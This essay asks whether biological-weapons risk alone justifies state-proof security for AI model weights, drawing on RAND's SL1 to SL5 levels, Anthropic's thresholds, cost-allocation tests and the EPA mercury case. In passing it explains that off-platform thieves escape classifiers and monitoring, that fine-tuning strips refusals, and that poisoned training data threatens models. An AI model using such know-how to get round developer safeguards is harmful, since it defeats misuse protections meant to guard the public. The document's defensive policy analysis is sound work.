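# Does biological risk alone justify protecting AI model weights against states?

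## Weight theft, security levels and biological capability thresholds

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers, learned in training, that encode what it can do, so anyone who copies them has the model. Leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models secret, but researchers and companies disagree about how well developers should protect them and against whom. Defending against criminal hackers is a familiar, though expensive, part of corporate security. Stopping a major power's intelligence service is far harder, and the measures it requires interfere with how a company does research and serves its customers.

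Advocates of this stronger protection argue that a stolen model might help somebody make biological weapons, assist with cyberattacks, speed up the thief's own AI research, or give a rival state a technology that it could not yet build. Whether the biological risk alone justifies the cost is a narrower question than whether the protection is worth having, and the answer depends on how some terms are defined.

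### What a thief gets

Most of the debate's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The report concentrates on weights because they are the product of the computing power, training data and improvements in method that go into a model. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to reproduce such weights has to assemble the same inputs again, whereas a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, to run a stolen copy. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and it may be possible to infer it from them.

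Developers have other defences against misuse of the models they sell. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, lists on its policy page four layers of defence that it planned in October 2024 for more capable systems: controls on who gets which kind of access, classifiers (AI models that screen prompts and answers in real time), slower monitoring of completed exchanges, and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals). A company can also close the account of a customer who repeatedly makes prohibited requests.

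These safeguards run on systems that the company controls and are not part of the weights. When a thief runs the model on other machines, no classifier screens the prompts, nobody reviews the logs, and the developer has no account to close and cannot send a patch. Refusals are slightly different because training puts them into the weights, but a short round of further training on new examples, known as fine-tuning, can remove them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that year, says in a footnote that safeguards are probably easy to remove by fine-tuning, so it may be difficult or impossible for a model to pass the company's misuse tests once others have its weights.

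A developer cannot take back a leaked model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites incidents at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in 2024. Developers of open-weight models have published the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back either, so there is no point in guarding particular copies.

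### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, among others. They compiled 38 ways to obtain model weights, from password cracking to bribery and armed break-in, and estimated how feasible each would be for five operational capacity classes of attacker (OC1 to OC5). Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) that should stop it. A protective measure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it guards against, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

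| Class of attack | Examples | Security level | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who attack at random | SL1 | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | Professional individual hackers; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority jobs | SL2 | Storage of weights on servers only, encryption in transit, compulsory external reviews |
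| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | World-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies; the routine work of the top cyber powers, which can mount over 100 such operations a year | SL4 | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
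| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 | A completely isolated network, drastic limits on suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

A class describes an operation and the effort behind it, so the same intelligence agency can fall under OC4 for a routine operation and OC5 for one that its government makes a top priority. "Protection against states" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of operation. RAND also warns that the classes are points along a continuum.

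### From SL3 to SL4

Much of SL3 concerns staff access to the weights. A company at this level authorises fewer staff to access the weights directly and lets the rest work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. This protects it from a disgruntled employee or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. At this level, RAND assumes that the attacker may be an insider, may have a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the software's maker), or may have studied the system for longer than its builders did.

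At SL4, RAND moves the crucial barriers from software into hardware, which may mean changing how data centres are set up. States have access to large numbers of zero-days and to techniques that may be years ahead of public knowledge, so any barrier made only of code may have an exploitable flaw. One example of an SL4 measure is a cap on the rate at which data can leave the system. Frontier weights run to terabytes, while the text of an answer is tiny by comparison. At one megabyte a second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and almost painless for legitimate users, while others thought it useless and harmful to those users.

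SL4 also includes confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect the weights even while a processor is using them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use. At SL4, the company also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and gives its security team the authority to resist pressure from other departments.

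According to RAND's feasibility estimates, eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals has no reason to defend against those eight.

### From SL4 to SL5

The adversary at SL5 may be the same state as before, but trying much harder. Except in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and rules stop even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. Software and hardware come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source. The model takes a constant time to compute its answers, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from the timing. Engineers are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated system to repair it, however urgent the fault.

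The exception for production use is large because a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet. RAND thought in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not feasibly defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called for new hardware that would let developers serve customers at SL5. It judged that nobody could yet achieve that level and expected that doing so would require help from the national security community.

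RAND's wording also becomes more cautious at the top of the scale. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading cyber powers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority ones. This caution reflects disagreement among the experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and opinions ranged between the two.

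The scale does not determine which level a given model needs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it from weights to the research know-how behind them, keeping the same five classes of attacker. The paper also presents the framework as descriptive. A company can use it to work out what defence against a chosen adversary would require, but choosing the adversary is a separate judgement about costs and benefits.

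### What "state-proof" means

"State-proof" is a convenient but imprecise term for the upper security levels. In a 2024 discussion of the post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter defined weights as state-proof if a top-priority Chinese effort to steal them, meaning one of China's three most important cyber operations of the year, would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. The commenter named SL5 as the rough equivalent and quoted RAND's description of OC5, which allows for up to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of the public state of the art. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation, using infrastructure their state has built over decades.

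This standard is weaker than the word suggests. Even at its upper end, one such campaign in ten succeeds. It also covers only a single campaign. If two states of that rank each tried independently, the chance of keeping the weights safe for two years would fall to between 64 and 81 per cent.

Another participant, who had once worked in formal security, replied that state-proof security does not exist. Part of the reply concerned the word "fully", which the first commenter had used and then withdrew, but the rest also applies to the 80 per cent figure. The participant argued that nobody can expect to protect a file in active use for two years against an effort of that size, that RAND's measures omit a number of standard espionage techniques, and that companies would never adopt the isolation and supply-chain rules. In the participant's experience, organisations faced with such demands put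 in something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.

No public evidence settles whether 80 per cent is attainable, and RAND's own experts were similarly divided. But the objection weakens the case for stronger security less than it may seem to. Suppose that SL5 measures cut a state's chance of success from near certainty to one half. They would fail the commenter's definition but still prevent half the thefts. The benefit depends on how much the probability of theft falls from one level to the next, and a developer can value that reduction without believing that any level is safe. It therefore makes sense to use "state-proof" to describe the aim of both SL4 and SL5, and to name the level wherever the difference matters.

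### The biological thresholds

AI companies tie precautions to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For biological weapons, these thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with the model than without it. Anthropic's policy has at different times contained three biological thresholds, which differ mainly in whom the model is helping.

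Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the novice threshold if it can significantly help individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and then deploy them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage, but they need not be new. The 2025 version, which called the threshold CBRN-3 and included radiological and nuclear weapons, compared what such people could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumed that they had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise to begin with. Anthropic's worry at this threshold was that many more people would become able to do this sort of damage.

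A model reaches the novel-weapons threshold when it can substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic describes a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading international universities. With the model, this team could design an agent and carry the work through to its release. Otherwise, even with the best models of 2023, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic does not specify whether the team works for a government, only that it has in mind the kinds of team that would be realistic for real-world threat actors.

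Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold, which explicitly concerned state programmes, to its policy on 31 March 2025. It covered models that could substantially uplift the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs" with their own expert teams, for example by designing new weapons, greatly accelerating existing work or lowering technical barriers. The working test was whether a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could, with the model's help, come close to a world-class state bioweapons team. This test does not quite match the threshold's focus on states, because a private group could also hire entry-level PhDs. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026, and the current version contains no threshold of this kind.

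### What is left after SL3

SL3 security would stop a person with an undergraduate degree who wants to cause mass death. If it works as RAND defines it, it would also stop a well-resourced terrorist organisation, or a criminal syndicate that might sell the weights to one. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that about ten non-state attackers have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks around zero-days, and stopping them would take SL4 or SL5. The only other thieves who would require those levels are states and the groups that work for them.

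Theft by a state could lead to biological harm if the state used the model in its own weapons programme or if the copy spread further. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a running series of forum posts, argues that as models grow more valuable, actors will have other reasons to steal them, and that a model stolen for those reasons could spread widely and greatly increase the risk from biological and similar weapons. A security level above SL3 would also leave some margin in case SL3 keeps out terrorists and criminals less reliably than it is defined to.

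For a developer already at SL3, the question is therefore whether the biological harm that SL4 would prevent is enough by itself to justify the whole step to SL4, and whether the further biological harm that SL5 would prevent is enough to justify the step from SL4 to SL5. This harm could come from the state that stole the model, from others who later obtained the copy, or from non-state thieves who would have got past SL3.

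## What it means for one reason to justify a policy alone

Whether biological harm is "enough by itself" to justify a step up in security can mean two things. It can mean whether a developer with no other worry would still pay for the step, or whether a developer with several worries would stop paying for it if the biological one disappeared. The answers can differ, and neither settles whether the step is worth taking when everything is counted. Three inequalities distinguish these three questions.

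### The standalone, combined and removal tests

Let C be the extra cost of moving up one security level, for example from SL3 to SL4, and let B be the value of the extra harm the move prevents, in the same units. Neither figure includes what the developer spent or gained by reaching the lower level. Both are expected values, so a 1% chance of preventing a loss of 500 counts as 5.

The size of B depends on which harms the developer counts. B(biology) counts only biological harm. B(all) counts harm from biology, cyberattacks, automated AI research (AI systems doing, or greatly speeding up, the work of improving AI) and great-power rivalry, and it enters each loss once even if the loss belongs under two headings. B(all but biology) leaves out the losses that are purely biological and keeps those that also belong under another heading. The tests are then:

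- **Standalone test:** B(biology) ≥ C. Biological harm covers the whole extra cost.
- **Combined test:** B(all) ≥ C. All the reasons together cover it.
- **Removal test:** B(all but biology) ≥ C. The other reasons still cover it without biology.

Biology is *sufficient* if it passes the standalone test. It is *necessary* if the policy passes the combined test but fails the removal test, which means the policy is worth adopting only if biology is counted. This happens when biology's contribution to the total, B(all) minus B(all but biology), is larger than the surplus, B(all) minus C.

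A reason can be sufficient to justify a policy, necessary to justify it, both or neither. When several good reasons support a policy, often none of them is sufficient or necessary, though people tend to expect an important reason to be at least one of the two.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. A step up in security costs an extra 10. It prevents biological harm worth 4, cyber harm worth 3, harm from automated research worth 6 and harm from rivalry worth 5, when each is counted separately. These add up to 18, but 5 of that is double counting, so the real total is 13. Of the 5, 2 is overlap between biology and the other reasons, and 3 is overlap among the others.

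Without biology, the separate benefits are 3 + 6 + 5 = 14. Subtracting the overlap of 3 leaves 11. Biology therefore adds only 2 to the total, although it is worth 4 when counted alone. The benefits stay the same in every row of this table, and only the cost changes:

| Extra cost | Standalone test (benefit 4) | Combined test (benefit 13) | Removal test (benefit 11) | Biology is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
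| 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Sufficient, not necessary |
| 10 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Neither |
| 12 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Necessary, not sufficient |
| 14 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Neither, and the step is not worth taking |

Biology is both sufficient and necessary only if it is worth more than the cost and the other reasons together are worth less. If biology were worth 14 instead of 4 and the overlaps stayed the same, it would be both at a cost of 12.

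At a cost of 10, a critic who says that biology alone does not justify the step and a supporter who says that the step is justified would both be right. At a cost of 12, the supporter could add that the step depends on biology. Only the cost differs between the two cases, and an error of a fifth would be small for a forecast of what new security hardware and procedures will cost.

A reason that isn't needed to justify a policy can still provide a margin of safety. At a cost of 10, the other three reasons, which total 11, justify the policy without biology. But if someone has overestimated them by slightly more than a tenth, their true value is just under 10, and biology's 2 makes up the difference. The decision still rests mainly on the other three.

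A policy that is still justified after any one reason is removed may not be justified after several are. If biology and cyber are both removed, automated research and rivalry remain, worth 6 + 5 = 11 minus any overlap between them. If that overlap is more than 1, they are worth less than the policy's cost of 10. A sceptic who doubts two reasons therefore has to remove both together.

Biology is worth 4 in the standalone test, because someone who cares only about biological harm counts no other benefits that could overlap with it. For someone who already accepts the other reasons, biology adds 2. Adding its 4 to the other reasons' 11 would give 15 and count the overlap twice.

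### Why no single purpose pays for a dam

Planners of American water projects have dealt with the same problem since at least the 1950s. One dam can hold back floods, store water for towns and create a lake for recreation, and most of its concrete serves all of these purposes. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' policy pamphlet *EP 1165-2-1*, the Departments of the Army and the Interior and the Federal Power Commission agreed on 12 March 1954 to accept three ways of dividing a project's costs among its purposes. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, the main federal dam builder in the western states, now prefer one of the three, the *separable costs-remaining benefits* method.

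The method divides a project's cost into separable and joint costs. A purpose's separable cost is the cost of the whole project minus what the project would cost if planners redesigned it without that purpose. The joint cost is what remains of the total after subtracting every purpose's separable cost, and no purpose causes it by itself.

Planners also set a ceiling on what they charge each purpose. The ceiling is either the purpose's benefit or the cost of the cheapest project that would deliver the same benefit alone, whichever is lower. They subtract the separable cost from this ceiling to get the "remaining benefit", and divide the joint cost in proportion to the remaining benefits. Fredericks, in *Cost Allocations*, a set of Corps slides, works through a dam that costs $15 million:

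| $ million | Flood control | Water supply | Recreation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| Cheapest single-purpose alternative | 12 | 8 | 10 | |
| Ceiling (lower of the two) | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| Cost of the project without this purpose | 12 | 13 | 13 | |
| Separable cost | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Remaining benefit | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Share of joint cost | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Total charge | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |

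No purpose in this example passes the standalone test. The largest benefit is $8 million and the dam costs $15 million, so a planner who insisted that one purpose justify the whole project would reject a dam that returns $19 million. Separate dams for flood control and recreation would each cost twice what they were worth, and a water-supply dam would only break even. In the joint project, each purpose can be charged less than its benefit only because the others share the cost. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Project Cost Allocations* (2013), its internal standard for such studies, states the principle that each purpose is "entitled to its fair share of the advantages" of the plan.

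Whether the removal test shows a reason to be necessary depends partly on whether the policy can be scaled down when that reason is removed. The invented example kept the cost fixed, so it didn't show this, but Fredericks's figures do. If the design can't change, removing recreation leaves benefits of $14 million against a cost of $15 million, and the dam fails. If the planners can redesign it, the cost falls to $13 million and the dam passes. The same is true of flood control. Water supply is necessary either way, because without it the benefits are $11 million and even the redesigned dam costs $13 million.

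Some real projects have purposes large enough to pass the standalone test. The Central Valley Project in California has seven authorised purposes. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Draft Central Valley Project Final Cost Allocation Study* (2019) put the cost to be divided among them at $17.0 billion in 2013 dollars, for present and future operations. It estimated benefits of $22.7 billion for water supply and $38.0 billion for flood control. Each benefit exceeds the entire cost, so either purpose is sufficient to justify the project without the other, and neither is necessary.

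The Bureau nevertheless charged flood control only $2.7 billion. It estimated that a project built solely to control floods could deliver the same protection for $5.3 billion, so it could charge flood control no more than that. Nobody who cared only about floods would have spent $17.0 billion when $5.3 billion would do. This limits the standalone test defined above, because the benefit from one reason can exceed a policy's cost and still not justify the policy if something cheaper would provide the same benefit. In the invented example, if a biology-only measure prevented the same biological harm at a cost of 2, biology could justify spending only 2, however large the benefit.

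Biological risk, as a reason to protect model weights, is closer to the Central Valley Project's water quality purpose. The separable cost of that purpose was zero, because removing it would not have made the dams and canals any smaller. Its benefit was about $1.5 billion, and the Bureau assigned it $0.7 billion of the joint cost. A thief who copies a model's weights gets its abilities in biology, hacking and research together, so the developer has to guard them together. Leaving biology out of the calculation does not make the hardware or the guards any cheaper. For a given model, nearly all of the cost is therefore joint, and the removal test should compare the remaining benefits with the full cost.

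The one exception is a model that a developer would guard at SL4 only because of its biological abilities. The cost of guarding that model can be separated out and attributed to biological risk alone. This could happen with a model that crossed a biological threshold well before it became very useful for cyberattacks or AI research.

Cost allocation divides the cost of a project after somebody has decided that it is worth building, so it does not replace the three tests. If the whole cost of 10 in the invented example were joint, and no cheaper alternative set a lower ceiling, the proportional rule would assign 4/18 of it, or about 2.2, to biology. Someone who cared only about biology would pay that share, because it is less than the 4 that biology is worth alone, but would refuse to pay the full 10.

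### The mercury rule

The US Supreme Court and four administrations have had to consider these distinctions in dealing with a regulation on American power plants. Mercury from coal-fired plants settles out of the air and enters the food chain through fish, and it can harm young children's brain development. The Clean Air Act allows the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate hazardous pollutants from power plants if it finds that doing so is "appropriate and necessary". The EPA issued the rule now known as the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards on that basis in 2011.

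The equipment that captures mercury also captures fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease. Economists call this a co-benefit, meaning a benefit other than the policy's official purpose. EPA expected to save thousands of lives each year, mostly by reducing these particles, according to Legal Planet's *Mercury Rising* (2015). EPA put the cost to industry at about $9.6 billion a year and the total benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion. Limiting mercury would by itself bring direct benefits of only $4 million to $6 million, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note on the case, *The Supreme Court Holds Unlawful EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*.

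By these figures, mercury fails the standalone test by a factor of at least 1,600. The rule passes the combined test, with benefits roughly four to nine times the cost. It also passes the removal test, because subtracting mercury's $6 million from $37 billion in benefits barely changes the total. Mercury is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to justify the rule's cost, but it was legally indispensable because EPA's authority to issue the rule came from the hazardous pollutants, not the particles.

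The $4 million to $6 million is a minimum. EPA could not put a dollar value on most of the harm from hazardous pollutants, so that harm counted as zero in the total. It would have to be enormous to close the gap, but other calculations can omit harms in the same way. Anyone who finds that a reason fails the standalone test should check how much of it the calculation included, especially when the harm is as hard to value as a rare catastrophe.

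### What the Supreme Court decided

The Court ruled five to four against EPA in *Michigan v. EPA* in June 2015. EPA had argued that it did not have to consider cost when it decided whether to regulate power plants at all. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, held that the phrase "appropriate and necessary" plainly includes cost in this setting and that the agency was wrong to ignore it.

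Scalia compared the $9.6 billion with the $4 million to $6 million and was "highly dismissive" of the co-benefits, according to Legal Planet's *MATS Rules Declared Invalid in Michigan v. EPA, 5-4* (2015). The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Implications of Michigan v. EPA for Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants* criticises the majority because this comparison leaves out thousands of premature deaths that the rule would prevent.

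The Court made that comparison without deciding whether co-benefits count. Crowell & Moring point out that it neither prescribed a type of cost analysis nor confined EPA to the benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants. It left the question open for the agency. Grossman (2015), in *Michigan v. EPA*, an article published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the ruling but notes that it requires only a reasonable consideration of cost. An agency need not put benefits into dollars or show that they exceed the costs. The Court therefore did not adopt the standalone test or any of the others.

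### The reversals from 2016 to 2026

EPA then answered the open question differently under different presidents. In 2016, under Barack Obama, it took cost into account and again found regulation appropriate and necessary. In 2020, under Donald Trump, it withdrew that finding but left the emission limits in force. It compared the cost of compliance mainly with the priced benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants and gave the particle benefits little weight, which came close to applying the standalone test. In 2023, under Joe Biden, it restored the finding. The decisions differed largely because the agency changed its view of which benefits it should count, not because the health effects of mercury and soot had reversed.

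The latest dispute is over a further tightening of the limits, which the Biden administration introduced in 2024 and the second Trump administration repealed in February 2026. AP's *Trump administration eases limits on coal plants for emitting mercury, other toxins* (2026) reports that the industry will return to the 2012 standards, which had already cut mercury emissions by nearly 90 per cent, and that EPA expects the change to save hundreds of millions of dollars. Industry groups had argued that the tougher limits, together with other rules, made coal plants too expensive to run. Environmental groups replied that the limits had saved lives.

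EPA's reasons for repealing its 2024 rule show how much the case for a policy can depend on the unit used to measure its benefits. The rule had cut the limit on filterable particles from existing coal plants by two-thirds, from 0.030 to 0.010 pounds per million British thermal units of heat. The agency regulates these particles as a stand-in for toxic metals other than mercury. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Repeals the 2024 Updates to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2026), EPA calculated that the tighter limit cost about $11.1 million for each ton of those metals removed, far more than it had accepted in earlier reviews. It also found that the remaining cancer risk from coal plants was very low. Cost per ton counts only the metals removed, so the ratio does not improve if cleaner filters also prevent heart attacks by removing soot.

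EPA's opponents dispute the cost as well as the benefit. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, claims in its press release *EPA Dismantles Protections for Mercury and Air Toxics From Power Plants* that most plants already met the 2024 limits or were on course to do so, and that many needed only to tune equipment they already had. Earthjustice represents community and environmental groups that sued over exemptions from the same rule, so its account is an advocate's, but the form of the argument is sound. If its claims are true, the incremental cost was small, and a small incremental benefit could have justified it.

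### Should co-benefits count?

The argument for counting a policy's unintended benefits is that they are real. If a filter installed to catch mercury also catches soot, it can prevent fatal heart attacks just as a soot regulation would. The power company pays for the filter once, and the filter has all of its effects regardless of which pollutant the rule targets. A government that counts a policy's unintended costs, such as plant closures or higher electricity bills, should count the unintended benefits too if it wants to be consistent. EPA had routinely done so, as Legal Planet noted when the Court ruled.

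The argument for requiring a rule to be justified by the harm it names is partly about authority. Congress gave EPA power over hazardous pollutants on particular terms, and regulated ordinary particles elsewhere in the same Act, with different procedures and limits. Those limits lose much of their force if the agency can use a mercury rule almost entirely to reduce soot. The argument is also about honesty. Mercury supplied at most about one six-thousandth of the benefits that were given a dollar value, so a public debate about mercury covered very little of what the rule did.

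The dam planners' method supports a further, economic objection. If nearly all of the benefit comes from reducing soot, a rule designed for soot might achieve it at lower cost. And if another regulation will reduce the same soot anyway, that reduction should not count as a benefit of the mercury rule.

These economic objections are good reasons to count co-benefits carefully, by subtracting what other policies will achieve and checking for cheaper ways to get the same result, but not to count a real benefit as zero. The objections about authority and honesty are stronger, but they concern who may impose a policy and how they should explain it. A policy can fail both tests and still have benefits that exceed its costs.

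The right test for model weights depends on who is deciding. A company choosing its own level of security has no statute specifying which harms count, so it should use the combined test. A government that wanted to compel SL4 under a law about biological weapons would be closer to EPA's position. Even if its policy were worth far more than it cost, the policy could be challenged on the grounds that most of its value came from preventing harms the law did not mention.

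## What state-proof security costs

Nobody appears to have published a figure for the extra cost of moving from SL3 to SL4 or from SL4 to SL5, the two steps that anyone arguing for state-proof security has to justify. Existing estimates are rough, mostly concern SL5, and come largely from people who want developers to reach it.

### Where developers stand

Companies do not publish their position on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to guess. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, put most AI companies between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, though a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists from AI companies,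 government and data-centre operators, and so has better access than most. But both estimates are personal judgements, and companies have had more than a year to improve since the second.

Anthropic has described its own costs without giving figures. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that the company introduced its "ASL-3" safeguards, which cover both misuse and theft of weights, in May 2025 at "reasonable costs" to its operations. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. The company warned that higher levels might not be similarly affordable and might be impossible without collective action.

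A company still working towards SL3 will have to spend more than one already there, but what it spends to reach SL3 is not a cost of protection against states.

### What SL4 and SL5 require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the SL5 Task Force, turns RAND's outline of SL5 into a first draft of detailed rules. This version covers only measures that a company must plan years ahead. The table compares RAND's requirements for SL4 with the SL5 requirements from RAND and the draft standard.

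| Category | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities and networks | Isolated storage for weights, more guards, no phones or other devices nearby | A network with no outside connection, inside shielded rooms built to the rules for US intelligence facilities |
| Hardware | Critical barriers in hardware; audited code on devices used for access | AI chips that can stop even their host computer from reading the weights |
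| Personnel | Occasional integrity tests and an advanced insider-threat programme | Five grades of vetting, and at least two fully vetted people present in the secure rooms |
| Supply chain | A strict list of permitted software | Suppliers limited to the company itself or extremely reliable sources, with tests for tampering and checks on subcontractors |

Under the draft standard, a company keeps the weights in "enclaves" within its isolated network. Each enclave occupies a single site, and a physical limit on outgoing data should stop a thief from removing the weights even if every other defence fails. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows must carry it out on encrypted disks. Companies now spread some training across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this rule might make such training infeasible.

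Chips take years to change, and manufacturers have to build security features into the design before production starts, so a company cannot add them in an emergency. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps even in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory. They also noted that commercial chip makers do not design against physical attack.

The enclaves' racks need shielding that cuts the power of radio signals ten-billionfold (100 decibels), because a state can reconstruct information from the signals that computers give off. The company must also screen all incoming data, including training data, for hidden attacks on its models. No reliable method exists, and under the draft, companies should fund research into one.

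### Time and money

RAND (2024) suggested that the measures needed to stop the most capable attackers might take five years to develop and deploy, though it offered that number as an example, not a forecast. Most of the basic improvements it recommended making immediately, such as giving fewer people access to the weights, would take about a year if companies prioritized them.

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. That target fits RAND's five years, but this is weak confirmation because the task force built on RAND's work. In 2025, Thiergart argued that the main infrastructure had to be ready in one to two years and that the effort had started about three years late. Thiergart was judging when companies would need the protection, which may be sooner than anybody can build it.

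The only public cost figure for SL5 facilities is "tens of billions" of dollars. It comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, proposes a two-to-three-year national programme coordinated by the White House. Government agencies would fund research on secure software and chips, improve vetting, and test small prototype data centres that could run models but not train them from scratch. They would then build the full-scale SL5 facilities with industry.

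This figure covers whole data centres, including the computers that a developer would need anyway. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion. SL5 measures would cost $3.2 billion if they added a tenth to the cost of such a site, and $16 billion if they added half. No published estimate shows which is closer, so the added cost of SL5 could be a small or a large part of Nevo's total.

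Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, but stressed that this was not a well-calibrated estimate. The guess is also from early 2024, and AI budgets are now much larger. Some security costs, such as shielding, grow with the number of data centres, but fixed costs, such as designing a secure chip, would now take a smaller share of the budget.

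Ladish reported that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, with plans to double again soon. This gives a sense of the staff a company needed at the lower levels, but nobody seems to have estimated the staff needed for SL4 or SL5. There is also no public estimate of the money or time needed for SL4. RAND says only that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next.

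Delay also costs money, because a data centre that opens a year late loses income while its chips become outdated. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 per cent of its value. If the loss grew in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion. The estimate is for delays in getting permits and electricity, but waiting for secure chips or specially built rooms would have the same effect.

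The draft standard also protects research know-how and guards against sabotage, but a company concerned only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys can adopt fewer of the facility rules. Someone who wants to stop a thief from running a stolen model to make biological weapons should compare the benefit with the cost of this cheaper version. But this version would leave research insights less protected. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of these insights, which can make it easier to build another dangerous model.

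### Slower research

Critics of strict security say it slows research and lets competitors catch up. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than lower levels. Its experts disagreed most about the measures that would most damage productivity and collaboration. Some insisted, for example, that a company must cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

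Safety research would also slow down. Interpretability researchers, who study how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour, need direct access to the weights. Under the draft SL5 standard, they would have to work inside an enclave, where the company bans interactive programming and runs only code that it has tested and cryptographically signed. They could not look at a result and immediately change the code. Much other safety research also consists of experiments on the most capable model available. If security delays those experiments while training continues, the company could end up understanding less about what its model might do.

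How much research slows depends partly on the design. RAND thinks companies can avoid much of the slowdown with the copy-resistant software interfaces it introduces at SL3. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce it by allowing faster work elsewhere on the isolated network, where AI models can write and run experiments in confined environments without a full human review of every program. Neither approach helps much when researchers have to examine the weights directly.

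Nevo responds to the objection by proposing that the government and companies develop the tools for SL5 now but adopt them only if a model becomes important enough, so that preparation would not by itself slow AI progress. This postpones the loss of research speed, but not the cost of designing chips and building rooms. And if a company takes six months to activate SL5 after discovering that a model is dangerous, a state has those six months to steal the weights from a less secure system.

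### Restricted access to useful models

SL5 may also stop a company from selling access to its best models. The network in the draft standard supports training and use inside the company but has no connection to the internet. Thiergart listed as an open question whether companies could still run models for customers at SL5. The special hardware RAND wanted developers to have for this purpose might eventually solve the problem, but until then a company would have to choose between SL5 and its online customers.

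The size of this loss depends on what the model is for. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research. They expect the value of its models to come increasingly from internal research rather than sales. Such a company could disconnect its most capable model and still use it for its most valuable work.

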